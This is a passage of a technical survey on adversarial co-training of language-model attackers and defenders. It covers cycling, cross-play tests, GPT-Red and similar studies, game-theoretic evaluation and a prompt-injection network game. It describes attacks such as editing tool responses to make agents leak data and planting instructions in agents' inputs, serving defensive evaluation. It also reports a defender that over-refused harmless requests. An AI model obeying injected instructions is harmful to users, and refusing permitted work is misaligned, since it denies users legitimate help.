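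$$x^{5/12}(1-x)^{7/12}\,y^{1/2}(1-y)^{1/2}.$$

This quantity is largest at the equilibrium, so two populations that start elsewhere can never reach it. They circle it forever, although their average shares over time converge to it.

The example illustrates a more general result. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves it for a broad family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. In two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, the players almost always return arbitrarily close to their starting point, infinitely often. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) explains this by comparing the players to a physical system without friction. Their total distance from the equilibrium behaves like energy, which such a system can't lose.

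Even the averages can fail to converge if the game changes. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez and Sim, 2021) studied games whose payoffs vary on a regular schedule, for example with the time of day or the season. The equilibrium stayed the same, but the players' average strategies sometimes didn't converge to it. The game also changes for deployed agents as they gain new tools and users, so a developer shouldn't rely on averages alone.

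Language-model training is noisier than these equations and takes finite steps, so it may settle where they predict circling, or swing more widely. The theory is a reason to check every co-training run for cycling, but it can't predict how often cycling happens.

### Two histories with the same scores

Plotting the attack success rate during training doesn't distinguish progress from repetition, because each point measures the current attacker against the current defender. A falling rate may mean that the defender improved, that the attacker got worse, or that the attacker happens to be using a method that this defender could already stop.

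The solution is to save copies of both sides during training, called checkpoints, and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. This is cross-play over time. Here is the table for a run that goes round the loop in the running example, with a new checkpoint after each switch:

| Attack success rate | Attacker 1 (A2) | Attacker 2 (A1) | Attacker 3 (A2) | Attacker 4 (A1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
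| Defender 1 (D1) | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Defender 2 (D2) | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Defender 3 (D1) | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Defender 4 (D2) | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |

And here is an invented run in which both sides really improve:

| Attack success rate | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Defender 2 | 20% | 70% | 85% | 90% |
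| Defender 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Defender 4 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 70% |

During training, attacker 1 meets defender 1, then defender 2 responds to attacker 1, then attacker 2 responds to defender 2, and so on. Both runs therefore produce the same training curve (80%, 20%, 70%, 10%, 80%, 20%, 70%) and differ only in the cells for pairings that did not occur during training.

In the second table, the rates fall or stay level going down each column, because later defenders are at least as good against every attacker. They rise or stay level going across each row, because later attackers are at least as good against every defender. In the first table, whole rows and columns repeat, which indicates a loop.

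A third pattern is forgetting, where a later defender does worse against an old attacker than an earlier defender did. The rates in that attacker's column fall and then rise again. Forgetting occurs in every loop, but it can also happen once, without the defender returning to an earlier strategy. To find out whether it was avoidable, the developer can train a new defender against all the saved attackers at once. If the new defender stops each of them as well as the best earlier defender did, the old skill was compatible with the new ones and the forgetting was avoidable. If it can't, there may be a trade-off between defences, as there is between D1 and D2, although the training may also have been too weak.

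The spacing of the checkpoints matters because a developer who saved one per complete loop would get identical rows and might conclude that training had converged. The attackers should also run live against each defender, since replaying their old messages would miss any ability they have to adjust. Testing ten checkpoints per side on 500 cases per pairing takes 50,000 runs.

A cross-play table covers only the saved attackers, even when it shows steady improvement. For example, the Go program that Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained for nine rounds still lost 81% of games, at 512 visits per move, to an attacker that was not used in its training. Cross-play therefore has to be combined with tests against attackers that were not used in training.

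### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest co-training project with published results. OpenAI trained a model to attack other models, using about as much computing power as for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

In each training episode, the attacker gets a goal, such as making an agent leak data, and may edit one tool response or a few unimportant files. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final attack. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both. The paper calls this self-play, although the attacker and the defenders are separate models.

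To study how attacker and defender affect each other, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which the attacker tried to make a model break instructions from a higher-priority message. The attacker's success rate against the defender it was training with repeatedly rose, then dipped when the defender learned to stop a strategy and the attacker moved on to another. The researchers call these dynamics healthy, but the curve alone would look much the same if the two sides were only repeating earlier strategies and defenses.

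Their cross-play results are much better evidence. They tested saved attackers against earlier and later defenders, and found that later attackers were almost uniformly better at breaking all of them. A cycling attacker would have lost some of its ability to beat old defenders, as attacker 2 does against defender 1 in the first table above.

This result concerns the attacker. A defender that kept forgetting what it had learned could still be losing to an attacker that forgot nothing. Wallace and colleagues report that the defender's robustness on tests held out from training rose fairly steadily during self-play, and ended higher than when they trained the defender against fixed attackers. Cycling therefore looks unlikely in these experiments, but they involved a fairly small defender and chat-style attacks, and agents with many tools may behave differently.

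Two comparisons suggest why this setup worked. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it got better against the defender it was training on but worse against others, though the paper gives no figures for this. When they trained both sides but used a single defender, the attacker often repeated a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders with different strengths made it look for each one's weaknesses. After a run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that had worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

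### How OpenAI tested the result

OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and held back several kinds of test material:

- The researchers sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.
- They kept one dataset out of training in each area, such as web search, and kept out agentic coding altogether.
- They had GPT-Red attack each model live, starting with GPT-5.3, in scenarios from a 2025 public competition.
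- They replayed the attacks that people had written for that competition.

On the first two kinds of test, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. In the live exercise, the average attack success rate per attempt fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that none of the human attacks had worked.

These tests go well beyond a fixed list, and the low rate in the live exercise is impressive because GPT-Red could try out its attacks on the model first. But OpenAI had trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5 and then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender had adapted last. In the running example, this is when D2 has just replaced D1 and the attack success rate is down to 20%. To find out what happens next, OpenAI would have had to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and then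 repeat the test.

In similar work since then, outside researchers Yin, Jin and colleagues trained attackers in stages. These attackers beat GPT-5.6-Luna in most test cases and GPT-5.6-Terra in almost half. The researchers used a different benchmark and counted success over ten attempts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 4%. But the results show that a low attack success rate for GPT-Red doesn't imply a low rate for an attacker trained on the new model.

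A score of 100% against the human attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. People wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models, and attacks tend to work less well on models they weren't developed against.

OpenAI also built the attacker, the defender, most of the test scenarios and the grading, so any assumption it made about what attackers can do, such as allowing them to edit only one tool response, probably affected both the training and the test. An outside tester might not share that assumption. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the live test was too harsh in one respect, because it left out the deployed product's extra safeguards.

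### Other co-training studies

Of four other studies, only *MAGIC* ran a test that could have detected cycling. It pitted attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved at first, but the defenders quickly caught up, and the attackers then struggled increasingly to improve. *MAGIC* concludes that the game had stabilized at an equilibrium.

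The lack of an obvious loop is good news, but the claim about equilibrium doesn't fit the paper's other results. Under its theorem, a defender at equilibrium never gives an unsafe reply. Yet AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack from outside the training pair, still succeeded 54.7% of the time against the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, down from 75.0% before training. When attacks were spread over several messages and counted as successful if any of ten strategies worked, the success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. It is more likely that the two sides stopped improving because the attacker in training no longer found new attacks than because neither side could do better.

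AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, updates the attacker and the defender at the same time. The study ran new adaptive attacks on the trained defender, which is a strong test of its final robustness. But it tested only one checkpoint per run, so the results couldn't show whether the attacker and defender had kept returning to earlier strategies during training.

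Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B and used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly, while GCG uses the target's internals to find strings of text that are usually unreadable:

| Outside attack | Before *MAGIC* | After *MAGIC* | Before AdvGame | After AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% | 45.0% | 7.2% |
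| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% | 61.6% | 25.3% |

Both studies use the same untrained model, but TAP's and GCG's success rates against it differ by 15 points or more between the studies. The attacks or the grading must have differed, so we can't safely conclude that one method is better. Within each study, training helped against all three attacks. AdvGame was designed for readable attacks, which may be why GCG is the most successful attack against it.

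The two studies had different results on whether the attacker needs to adapt during training. AdvGame's defender was less safe when the attacker never learned better attacks, with an attack success rate of 16.6% on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of adversarial prompts, compared with 8.5% when the attacker adapted. In *MAGIC*, the defender trained against a frozen attacker did better on a version of the same test, at 12.7% compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it complied with only 81.2% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 94.5% for the full method, so some of its apparent safety probably came from refusing too much.

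AdvGame also does something similar to fictitious play. It generates training examples from a moving average of each model's recent parameters, so neither side responds only to the other's latest version. Without the moving average, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. The paper's explanation is that training on the latest version can make a model overfit to recent changes. But averaging parameters isn't the same as mixing strategies, and nobody checked whether the run without averaging was cycling.

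*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, updated the attacker and defender in turn, switching every ten steps. Rewards for both fluctuated, then levelled off after about 500 steps. This plateau could easily be mistaken for an equilibrium. The attacker had narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests, which the researchers suggest may be why the defender remained weak against unfamiliar jailbreaks. On DAN, a collection of role-playing prompts, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against the study's best defender, compared with 10.3% against AdvGame.

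The study tested the defender only on fixed benchmarks, so it couldn't have detected cycling. It did test attackers on three models not used in training, where the best attacker, from a run that trained only the attacker, succeeded in 82% to 93% of cases. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that attackers trained alone generalize worse, because the study didn't compare this attacker with a co-trained one on the same models.

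In the fourth study, *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), Hemberg, Liu and colleagues evolved teams of attacking and defending programs in a simulated military network. They kept ten candidates on each side and produced each new generation by varying the higher-scoring ones. When only one side evolved, its scores rose and stayed high. Scores peaked lower and fluctuated more when both sides evolved, and in one version they appeared to oscillate.

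An opponent that keeps improving is harder to beat, so lower scores don't mean that co-evolution produced weaker programs. As Hemberg and colleagues point out, the best program's score can drop even when the program hasn't changed. The oscillation may have been cycling, but an arms race with alternating gains would produce the same curve. Playing old generations against new ones would have shown whether it was cycling or an arms race. The researchers acknowledge that they also didn't test their programs against opponents from outside the co-evolution.

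### Keeping old opponents

If cycling comes from responding only to the latest opponent, the natural remedy is to keep the earlier ones in training. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, did this for agents that use tools. Both the attacker and the defender trained against a mixture of current and past opponents. Here are the results of a single run of each version, before a final stage of training:

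| Past opponents in training | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| None | 51.7% |
| Past attackers only | 52.2% |
| Past defenders only | 52.7% |
| Both | 54.1% |

This is the order we would expect from fictitious play, but the differences are small, and single runs can easily vary by a point or two. Either the two sides weren't cycling much, or the mixture didn't stop them.

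The final stage made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues ran their saved attackers against stronger models, collected examples in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those examples. The adaptive attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 0.2%, and safe completion rose from 54.8% to 76.2%. The attacker in this comparison could revise its messages during a task, but its weights were the same for every defender. As with GPT-Red, these rates were measured before an attacker had trained against the final defender.

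*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of an attacker whose tasks stop helping the defender learn. The attacker invents whole tasks, including the user's request and the tools. The defender learns nothing from a task if every try earns the same reward, so the researchers give more weight to tasks where the results vary. They report that both sides improved during training and that the attacker's gains carried over to much larger models.

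In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, a position paper without experiments, Raj and Deb (2026) propose evolving a population of jailbreaks and a population of safeguards in turns, scoring each candidate against every member of the other population. They argue that scoring against many opponents stops a candidate from overfitting to one. They would also keep several goals separate, such as blocking attacks and not refusing harmless requests, so that a developer could choose between trade-offs. The method comes from military simulations.

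That argument is plausible, but the opponents all belong to the current generation, so both populations could still cycle through the same strategies. Hemberg and colleagues also scored every candidate against the whole opposing population, and one of their versions still seemed to oscillate. Saving old generations and testing against them would address this, but it would require more runs. Raj and Deb acknowledge that the amount of computation is already a problem, because each pairing requires calls to a language model instead of a lightweight simulation. With 20 candidates on each side and 100 cases per pairing, a single generation would take 40,000 runs. They also leave open whether the process still converges when many populations evolve on different schedules.

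## Empirical game-theoretic analysis: building a game from measured results

A table of results for every saved attacker against every saved defender can reveal cycles, and it also defines a game. Solving the game gives the best mixture of the tested defences and the highest success rate that any tested attacker can achieve against that mixture. The four success rates in the running example were given, but for a real system testers have to choose the policies, measure the results and work out how far to trust the solution. Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a set of methods for doing this, and it predates language models.

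### Origins in automated trading

Economists can solve simple auctions on paper, but auctions with several goods, several bidders and private information quickly become too complicated to solve and are much easier to simulate. Wellman and colleagues trace empirical game-theoretic analysis to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, on agents that bid for places in a supply chain. Walsh simulated combinations of bidding strategies, estimated the payoffs and found approximate equilibria among the strategies he tested. In a 2002 paper, Walsh and a group at IBM were the first to argue explicitly for this kind of analysis. The approach got its name around 2006 at the University of Michigan, where Wellman's group developed it further.

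Much of the early work studied the Trading Agent Competition, in which research groups entered programs that traded in simulated markets. The groups had mostly developed their programs independently, so analysts had to work out afterwards how the programs affected each other. One study helped explain the bouts of ruinous price cutting in the 2003 supply-chain tournament.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small auction. Three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, and the highest bidder for each good pays their own bid. Each bidder always bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the good is worth to them at that point. In 10,000 simulations of each combination, bidders earned 51.5 on average when all three bid 30%. A bidder who switched to 50% while the others stayed at 30% earned 44.2, and one who switched to 70% earned 28.9. Nobody gains by switching alone, so all three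 bidding 30% is an equilibrium of the game with these three bidding rules.

### The method step by step

Applied to an AI agent that reads email, the method works like this:

1. Choose a few strategies for each side, such as three versions of the defence and four ways of attacking.
2. Run every pairing many times in a simulator, which here is a test environment with invented inboxes and tools.
3. Average the results of each pairing to get a payoff table. If the game is general-sum, each cell needs one payoff for the attacker and another for the defender.
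4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Search outside the table for a strategy that does better against the other side's equilibrium mixture.
6. Add any such strategy to the table, measure its results against the strategies already there, and solve again. Stop when the search finds no improvement or time runs out.

Step 2 usually takes the most time. In one study of the supply-chain competition, each simulated game took seven hours of processor time, and the results depended heavily on how much customers happened to buy. Adjusting for demand cut the number of simulations needed by up to half. Testers of AI agents can get a similar benefit by giving every defence the same test cases, so that no defence scores well just because its cases were easier.

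Checking a proposed equilibrium takes fewer simulations than finding one. With 20 defences and 20 attacks, the table has 400 cells. To check whether one defence and one attack form an equilibrium, a tester needs only the 39 cells in that defence's row and that attack's column. These cells hold the results of every switch that one side could make alone. Checking an equilibrium in mixed strategies requires the row or column for every strategy in the mixtures.

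### From real attackers to a table

The solution describes the table, and several simplifications separate the table from real attackers. Each one adds an error:

| Level | What it covers for an email agent | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying game | Real attackers, users and inboxes | None |
| Simulator | Everything both sides can do in the test environment | The environment leaves out or distorts real possibilities |
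| Restricted game | Only the policies in the table, with their exact success rates | Better policies may be missing |
| Empirical game | The same policies, with measured success rates | Luck affects the measurements |

More runs reduce only the error from random variation. Searching for new strategies can find missing policies, as long as the simulator allows them. To reduce error from the simulator itself, the tester has to make it more realistic.

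Regret can refer to either the tested strategies or all possible ones, and the difference matters a great deal here. Let $X_i$ be the strategies that the tester has included for player $i$, and $S_i$ all the strategies available to that player. The regret of a pair of strategies $\sigma$ within the tested set is the most that either player could gain by switching to another tested strategy:

$$\epsilon^{X}(\sigma) = \max_i \left[\max_{s_i' \in X_i} u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})\right].$$

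Replacing $X_i$ with $S_i$ gives the regret against all strategies, $\epsilon^{S}(\sigma)$. It can't be smaller than $\epsilon^{X}(\sigma)$, because $S_i$ includes every strategy in $X_i$. If a tester includes only D1 and A1, both players have zero regret within the tested set, because neither has an alternative. Adding A2 raises the attacker's regret to 70 percentage points.

The auction has the same limitation. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a 40% bid, which earned 50.5 against two bidders at 30%, so the equilibrium still holds with that bid included. But the lowest tested bid did best, which suggests trying 20% next. Zero regret among the tested bids doesn't show how a 20% bid would do.

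### Policy-space response oracles

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Marc Lanctot and other researchers at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to automate the search for new strategies, a method they call policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is a procedure that returns an exact or approximate best response. In the simplest version, called double oracle, each side trains a new policy against the other side's current equilibrium mixture.

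Here is double oracle on the running example, starting with only D1 and A1:

| Round | Defences in the table | Attacks in the table | Attack success rate at equilibrium | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | 10% | A2, with 80% against D1 |
| 2 | D1 | A1, A2 | 80% | D2, with 20% against A2 |
| 3 | D1, D2 | A1, A2 | 45% | None |

In round 1, the defender has nothing to add because D1 is already its best response to A1. Adding A2 raises the attack success rate to 80%, because D1 is still the only defence in the table. The defender then finds D2, and the tester also measures D2 against A1, which fills the last entry in the table, 70%. Solving the complete table gives the same mixture as before, in which D1 has probability 5/12. Neither attack succeeds more than 45% of the time against this mixture, so the process stops.

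Two sides that always switch to the best response can cycle through the same strategies forever. PSRO avoids this by keeping the old strategies and responding to a mixture of them. The 2017 paper treats responding only to the latest opponent as a special case of PSRO, with all the weight on the newest strategy. Giving every earlier strategy equal weight essentially reproduces fictitious play.

The equilibrium rate in the table rises from 10% to 80% and then falls to 45%. Adding an attack can't lower this rate, and adding a defence can't raise it. The attainable level of robustness can therefore look too high if the table is missing attacks, or too low if it is missing defences. But once a developer has chosen a mixture of defences, only missing attacks matter, because a better defence that nobody has deployed doesn't change how well attacks work against the chosen mixture.

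The order in which the tester adds strategies also matters. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies in which adding them one at a time, in the wrong order, raises the solution's regret against the full set from 3 to 4 to 5 before it falls to 0. Adding the best response to the first strategy would have reached the equilibrium in one step.

However, Lanctot's group argued that best responses to the current equilibrium overfit to the few opponents it uses, and proposed giving every earlier strategy at least a small probability during training. Another option is to train against the mixture with the lowest regret in the full game. This guarantees that the lowest achievable regret never rises, but the mixture is hard to compute, and training against it has sometimes done worse than other options in experiments. According to Wellman and colleagues, nobody knows which target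 is best to train against in a given game. Work on this continues, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

### When the measured rates are wrong

Suppose a tester measures each success rate in the running example with an error of 5 percentage points, and gets 15% and 75% for D1, and 75% and 15% for D2. The solution of this table is to choose between the defences with a fair coin flip, which gives an attack success rate of 45%. A2 would actually succeed 50% of the time, so a developer who promised 45% would slightly overstate the system's robustness.

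If every measured payoff is within $\tau$ of the truth, an equilibrium of the measured table has a regret of at most $2\tau$ in the true game with the same strategies. The measurements may overstate a player's current payoff by $\tau$ and understate the payoff of an alternative by $\tau$, so a switch that seems to gain nothing could gain $2\tau$. In the example, $2\tau$ is 10 points and the attacker's actual regret is 5.

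The next question is how many runs it takes to get every payoff within $\tau$. For a table with $K$ success rates, a standard result in statistics called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of independent runs per cell:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\tau^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that at least one rate is off by more than $\tau$. With four cells, $\tau$ at 5 points and $\delta$ at 5%, this comes to about 1,015 runs per cell. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. For ten attackers and ten defenders with 500 runs per pairing, $\tau$ is about 9 points, so the guaranteed limit on regret is 18 points. That is a weak guarantee for 50,000 runs.

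The actual error is often much smaller than these worst-case limits. In a small auction with 20 samples per combination, Wellman and colleagues calculated that the payoffs were probably within 5.63 of the truth, which was too loose to be useful. They then used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty. They repeatedly drew 20 results per combination, with replacement, from the data already collected, rebuilt the table and recalculated the regret of the original solution. The average regret was 0.24, and 95% of the repetitions gave 0.72 or less. The true regret, which they could calculate exactly for this auction, was 0.01. But bootstrapping, like the worst-case limits, covers only strategies already in the table.

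### Measuring only the cells that matter

The $2\tau$ bound depends on the worst error anywhere in the table, even if that error is in a cell that has no effect on the solution. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, prove a sharper version. Let $e_{ij}$ be the size of the error in the defender's payoff when defence $i$ meets attack $j$, and let $q_j$ be the probability of attack $j$ in the attacker's equilibrium mixture. If the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the measured table, then

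$$\text{defender's regret} \;\le\; 2\max_i \sum_j q_j\, e_{ij} \;\le\; 2\tau.$$

An error in a measured result affects the defender's regret in proportion to how often the attacker uses that attack, so errors on unused attacks don't affect it. The attacker's regret depends in the same way on how often the defender uses each defence. An error in a cell that pairs an unused defence with an unused attack therefore affects neither player's regret. The tester still has to measure unused attacks against the defences in the mixture, because the attacker might switch to one of them.

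If an equilibrium uses $s_D$ of $n_D$ defences and $s_A$ of $n_A$ attacks, the number of relevant cells is

$$B^* = n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A.$$

In a table with 21 strategies per side, the rows and columns for the strategies in use contain 80 of the 441 cells if each side uses two strategies, but 360 if each side uses twelve. A developer who only wants to know the best tested attack against a mixture of two defences needs just the two rows for those defences, which contain 42 cells.

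Lanier and colleagues estimate which strategies will appear in the equilibrium as they simulate, since this can't be known until the table is solved. Their method, regret-weighted payoff sampling, trains a small model on all the results so far to fill in the missing cells. It then solves many slightly different versions of the table to see which strategies tend to appear in the equilibrium. Next, it simulates the cell with the best combination of an uncertain payoff and strategies that are likely to appear in the equilibrium.

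About 15% of the time, the method picks a cell at random instead. Lanier and colleagues prove that some randomness is necessary. The model receives only a short summary of each strategy, and two strategies with the same summary can have very different payoffs. If a new attack has the same summary as a weak old one, a fixed rule based on summaries and past results may never test it.

They tried the method inside PSRO on two invented games. In the first, each strategy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs. The second is a version of Blotto, the game of dividing units among several fields. These are the average regrets after twelve rounds, measured against all 21 strategies per side and given as a fraction of the payoff range:

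| Method | Simulator runs | Hidden-quality game | Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random choice of cells | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Simulating every new cell | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Minimum-regret-first search is an older method that takes the pair of strategies with the lowest known regret and tests another switch away from it. With the same number of runs, the new method clearly beat it in both games. The new method did about as well as simulating every cell in the hidden-quality game, where the difference could be chance, but worse in Blotto. The Blotto result fits the formula for $B^*$, since the equilibrium used about twelve strategies per side, which made most cells relevant. About 62% of the gain over random choice came from the model that fills in missing cells, and the rest came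 from choosing cells well.

The sharper bounds are of limited practical use. In 240 test runs, the sharpest was on average a quarter of the standard $2\tau$ bound, but calculating it requires the true payoffs, which a tester doesn't have. Lanier and colleagues write in their conclusion that these bounds need no access to the true payoffs, which contradicts their analysis. They also provide a separate guarantee that uses only simulated results, assumes that every unmeasured alternative has the highest possible payoff, and adds a margin for sampling error. With four runs per cell, the average guaranteed limit on regret was between 0.52 and 0.94, depending on the game, while the actual average regret was between 0.017 and 0.062. Lowering the limit to 0.10 in a game with 80 relevant cells would take 8,080 runs, compared with 1,764 for simulating all 441 cells four times each.

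### A network of agents exposed to prompt injection

Lanier and colleagues also built a security game about prompt injection. The defender runs a network of agents that send each other messages, and the attacker tries to plant instructions in what the agents read. The attacker can add a goal to an agent's normal task, which raises little suspicion because the agent still does the task. The attacker can also redirect one of the agent's tool calls, which does more damage but is easier to detect. A subverted agent can pass the instructions on to others.

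The defender can audit an agent, prompt it again, reset it or cut it off from the network. Audits are unreliable, and resets erase useful history. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe the agents to find out which ones it still controls. The two sides value the agents' goals differently, which makes the game general-sum.

The experiment used seven policies per side. All the methods started with the results for six on each side, which left 13 cells to simulate. Regret-weighted sampling reached its lowest regret after simulating one cell, whereas a version that used the same model but chose cells at random needed four. In CyGym, an existing simulator of attacks on ordinary computer networks, choosing at random worked about as well, so most of the benefit there came from the model. The method had no advantage over simpler ones in Cyberwheel, a third simulator, where the differences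 between policies were smaller than the measurement noise.

These results show that a tester can sometimes solve a table with few simulations, but they are not evidence of how well real agents resist prompt injection. Each agent in the game is a node that is either benign or malicious, and the paper does not name a language model that controls it. The regret also covers only the seven policies on each side, so an attack outside that set could do much better.

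### Scammers and scam-baiters

*Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, October 2026) is a small study that applied the method to conversations between language models. It simulated phone calls between a scammer who wants a victim's card details and a "baiter" who pretends to be a victim to waste the scammer's time. Each side had ten strategies taken from research on scams and persuasion. For example, the scammer could use urgency or reassurance, and the baiter could stall, ask questions or invent information.

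Three models played 100 calls each, with the same model in both roles. Before each turn, the model saw results from up to 20 recent calls and chose a strategy. The scammer's score rose as it collected card details and fell as time passed, and the baiter's score was the exact opposite. The researchers averaged the scores for each pair of strategies, solved the resulting table for each model, and compared the baiter's equilibrium mixture with what the model had done:

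| Model | Baiter's main equilibrium strategy | How often the model used it | Scammer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Asking questions, 72% | 70% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | Inventing information, 54% | 14% | 49% |
| Mixtral | Stalling, 29% | 27% | 88% |

Basta and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that baiters do better the closer they are to equilibrium. On both measures of distance, Mixtral was closer to its equilibrium than GPT-4, but the scammer won 88% of Mixtral's calls and only 49% of GPT-4's. Each model also had a different equilibrium and played against itself, so DeepSeek's good result may partly reflect DeepSeek being a weak scammer.

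A more basic problem with the payoff table is that the score for a turn depends on how much the scammer has already learned. A baiting strategy that models tend to use early in the call, before any card details have come out, will look better than one they use late, even if it works no better. Some cells also have hardly any data. GPT-4 chose one baiting strategy in about 0.1% of its 3,500 turns, which is three or four turns for a whole row of ten cells. Assigning strategies at random, or fixing each side's mixture for a whole call and comparing final results, would avoid both problems.

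There is better evidence that adapting helped. Compared with an earlier system that used fixed instructions, calls lengthened from 23 turns to 42 with DeepSeek and from 21 to 29 with Mixtral, but stayed at 35 with GPT-4. However, all the scammers were simulated, and nobody searched for strategies beyond the ten on each side.

### Strategies that nobody thought of

The main objection to this method is that its solution doesn't account for strategies missing from the game. Suppose someone discovers a third attack in the running example, A3, which succeeds 90% of the time against D1 and 60% against D2. Against the mixture that was supposed to hold attackers to 45%, A3 succeeds in $\frac{5}{12} \times 90 + \frac{7}{12} \times 60 = 72.5\%$ of attempts. More runs of A1 and A2 would not have revealed this, and every bound on sampling error would still have held.

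Once the tester knows about A3, solving the table again gives a mixture that uses D1 only one time in nine and limits attackers to about 63%. The method therefore handles a new attack well once somebody has found it. Its defenders reply that automated search can find many of these attacks. Wellman and colleagues report that reinforcement learning produced better strategies than people had written by hand in several trading games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate new policies, which could widen the search further.

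A tester can also aim the search at strategies that would change the conclusion. Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, did this to study whether a network's members would voluntarily follow a security protocol in which computers accept new connections only through introductions from existing contacts. They took the equilibrium with the most compliance and searched for a profitable way to break the rules, then took the one with the least compliance and searched for a profitable way to follow them. They found substantial but not universal compliance, enough to meet the protocol's security goals.

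They accept that a restricted search won't give the exact solution of the underlying game, but argue that it can still answer a coarser question, such as whether members comply. A developer could similarly ask whether any attack succeeds more than 50% of the time against a given mixture of defences, and search only for attacks that might. Finding one would settle the question, but if the search finds none, the reliability of the answer depends on how good the search was.

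PSRO makes this dependence easy to overlook, because it stops when the oracles find no improvement. If its oracle had been the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained only against GPT-5.6-Terra, PSRO would have stopped immediately and reported an attack success rate of 0%, even though their staged attacker could beat that model. The stopping rule is sound when the oracles compute exact best responses, but when they train attackers, finding no improvement may only mean that training failed.

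Even a perfect search covers only what the simulator allows. For example, if a real attacker can plant text in two tool responses that look harmless separately, training under GPT-Red's limit of one response will never find the attack. Somebody has to notice the omission and add the possibility to the simulator. In their survey, Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that testers usually can't determine from theory how close a restricted game's solution is to the full game's, so confidence has to come mostly from experiments. One useful experiment would be to invite attackers who didn't help build the table or the simulator, and check whether their success rate stays below the one the solution predicts.

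## Nash averaging: weighting opponents by an equilibrium

Solving a payoff table gives the attacker's best mixture of the tested attacks. A tester can use that mixture's probabilities as weights when averaging each defence's results. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called it Nash averaging. They wanted ratings that stay the same when somebody adds a copy of an agent or task to the table, a property now usually called clone invariance.

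### How copies change a ranking

In the running example, D1 and D2 tie with a plain average of 45%. Suppose a tester adds a reworded copy of A1 that succeeds exactly as often as the original:

| Attack success rate | A1 | Copy of A1 | A2 | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 33% | 45% |
| D2 | 70% | 70% | 20% | 53% | 45% |

D1 now looks 20 points better, although neither defence has changed and attackers can't do anything new. If the tester had reworded A2 instead, D2 would lead by 20 points, with 37% to D1's 57%. In the enlarged table, the attacker's best mixture gives A1 and its copy a probability of 1/4 each and A2 a probability of 1/2. With these weights, both defences stay at 45%.

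Copies are hard to avoid when testing AI agents, because an automated attacker can produce hundreds of variants of one idea. They also don't have to be exact to cause trouble. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which three agents attempt three tasks, and somebody then adds a slight variant of the third task. Higher scores are better:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average without variant | Average with variant |
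|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

The variant reverses the ranking. Nash averaging gives task 1 a weight of about 70% and task 3 about 30%, with or without the variant. Under these weights, agents A and C tie at 85.06 and agent B scores 85.

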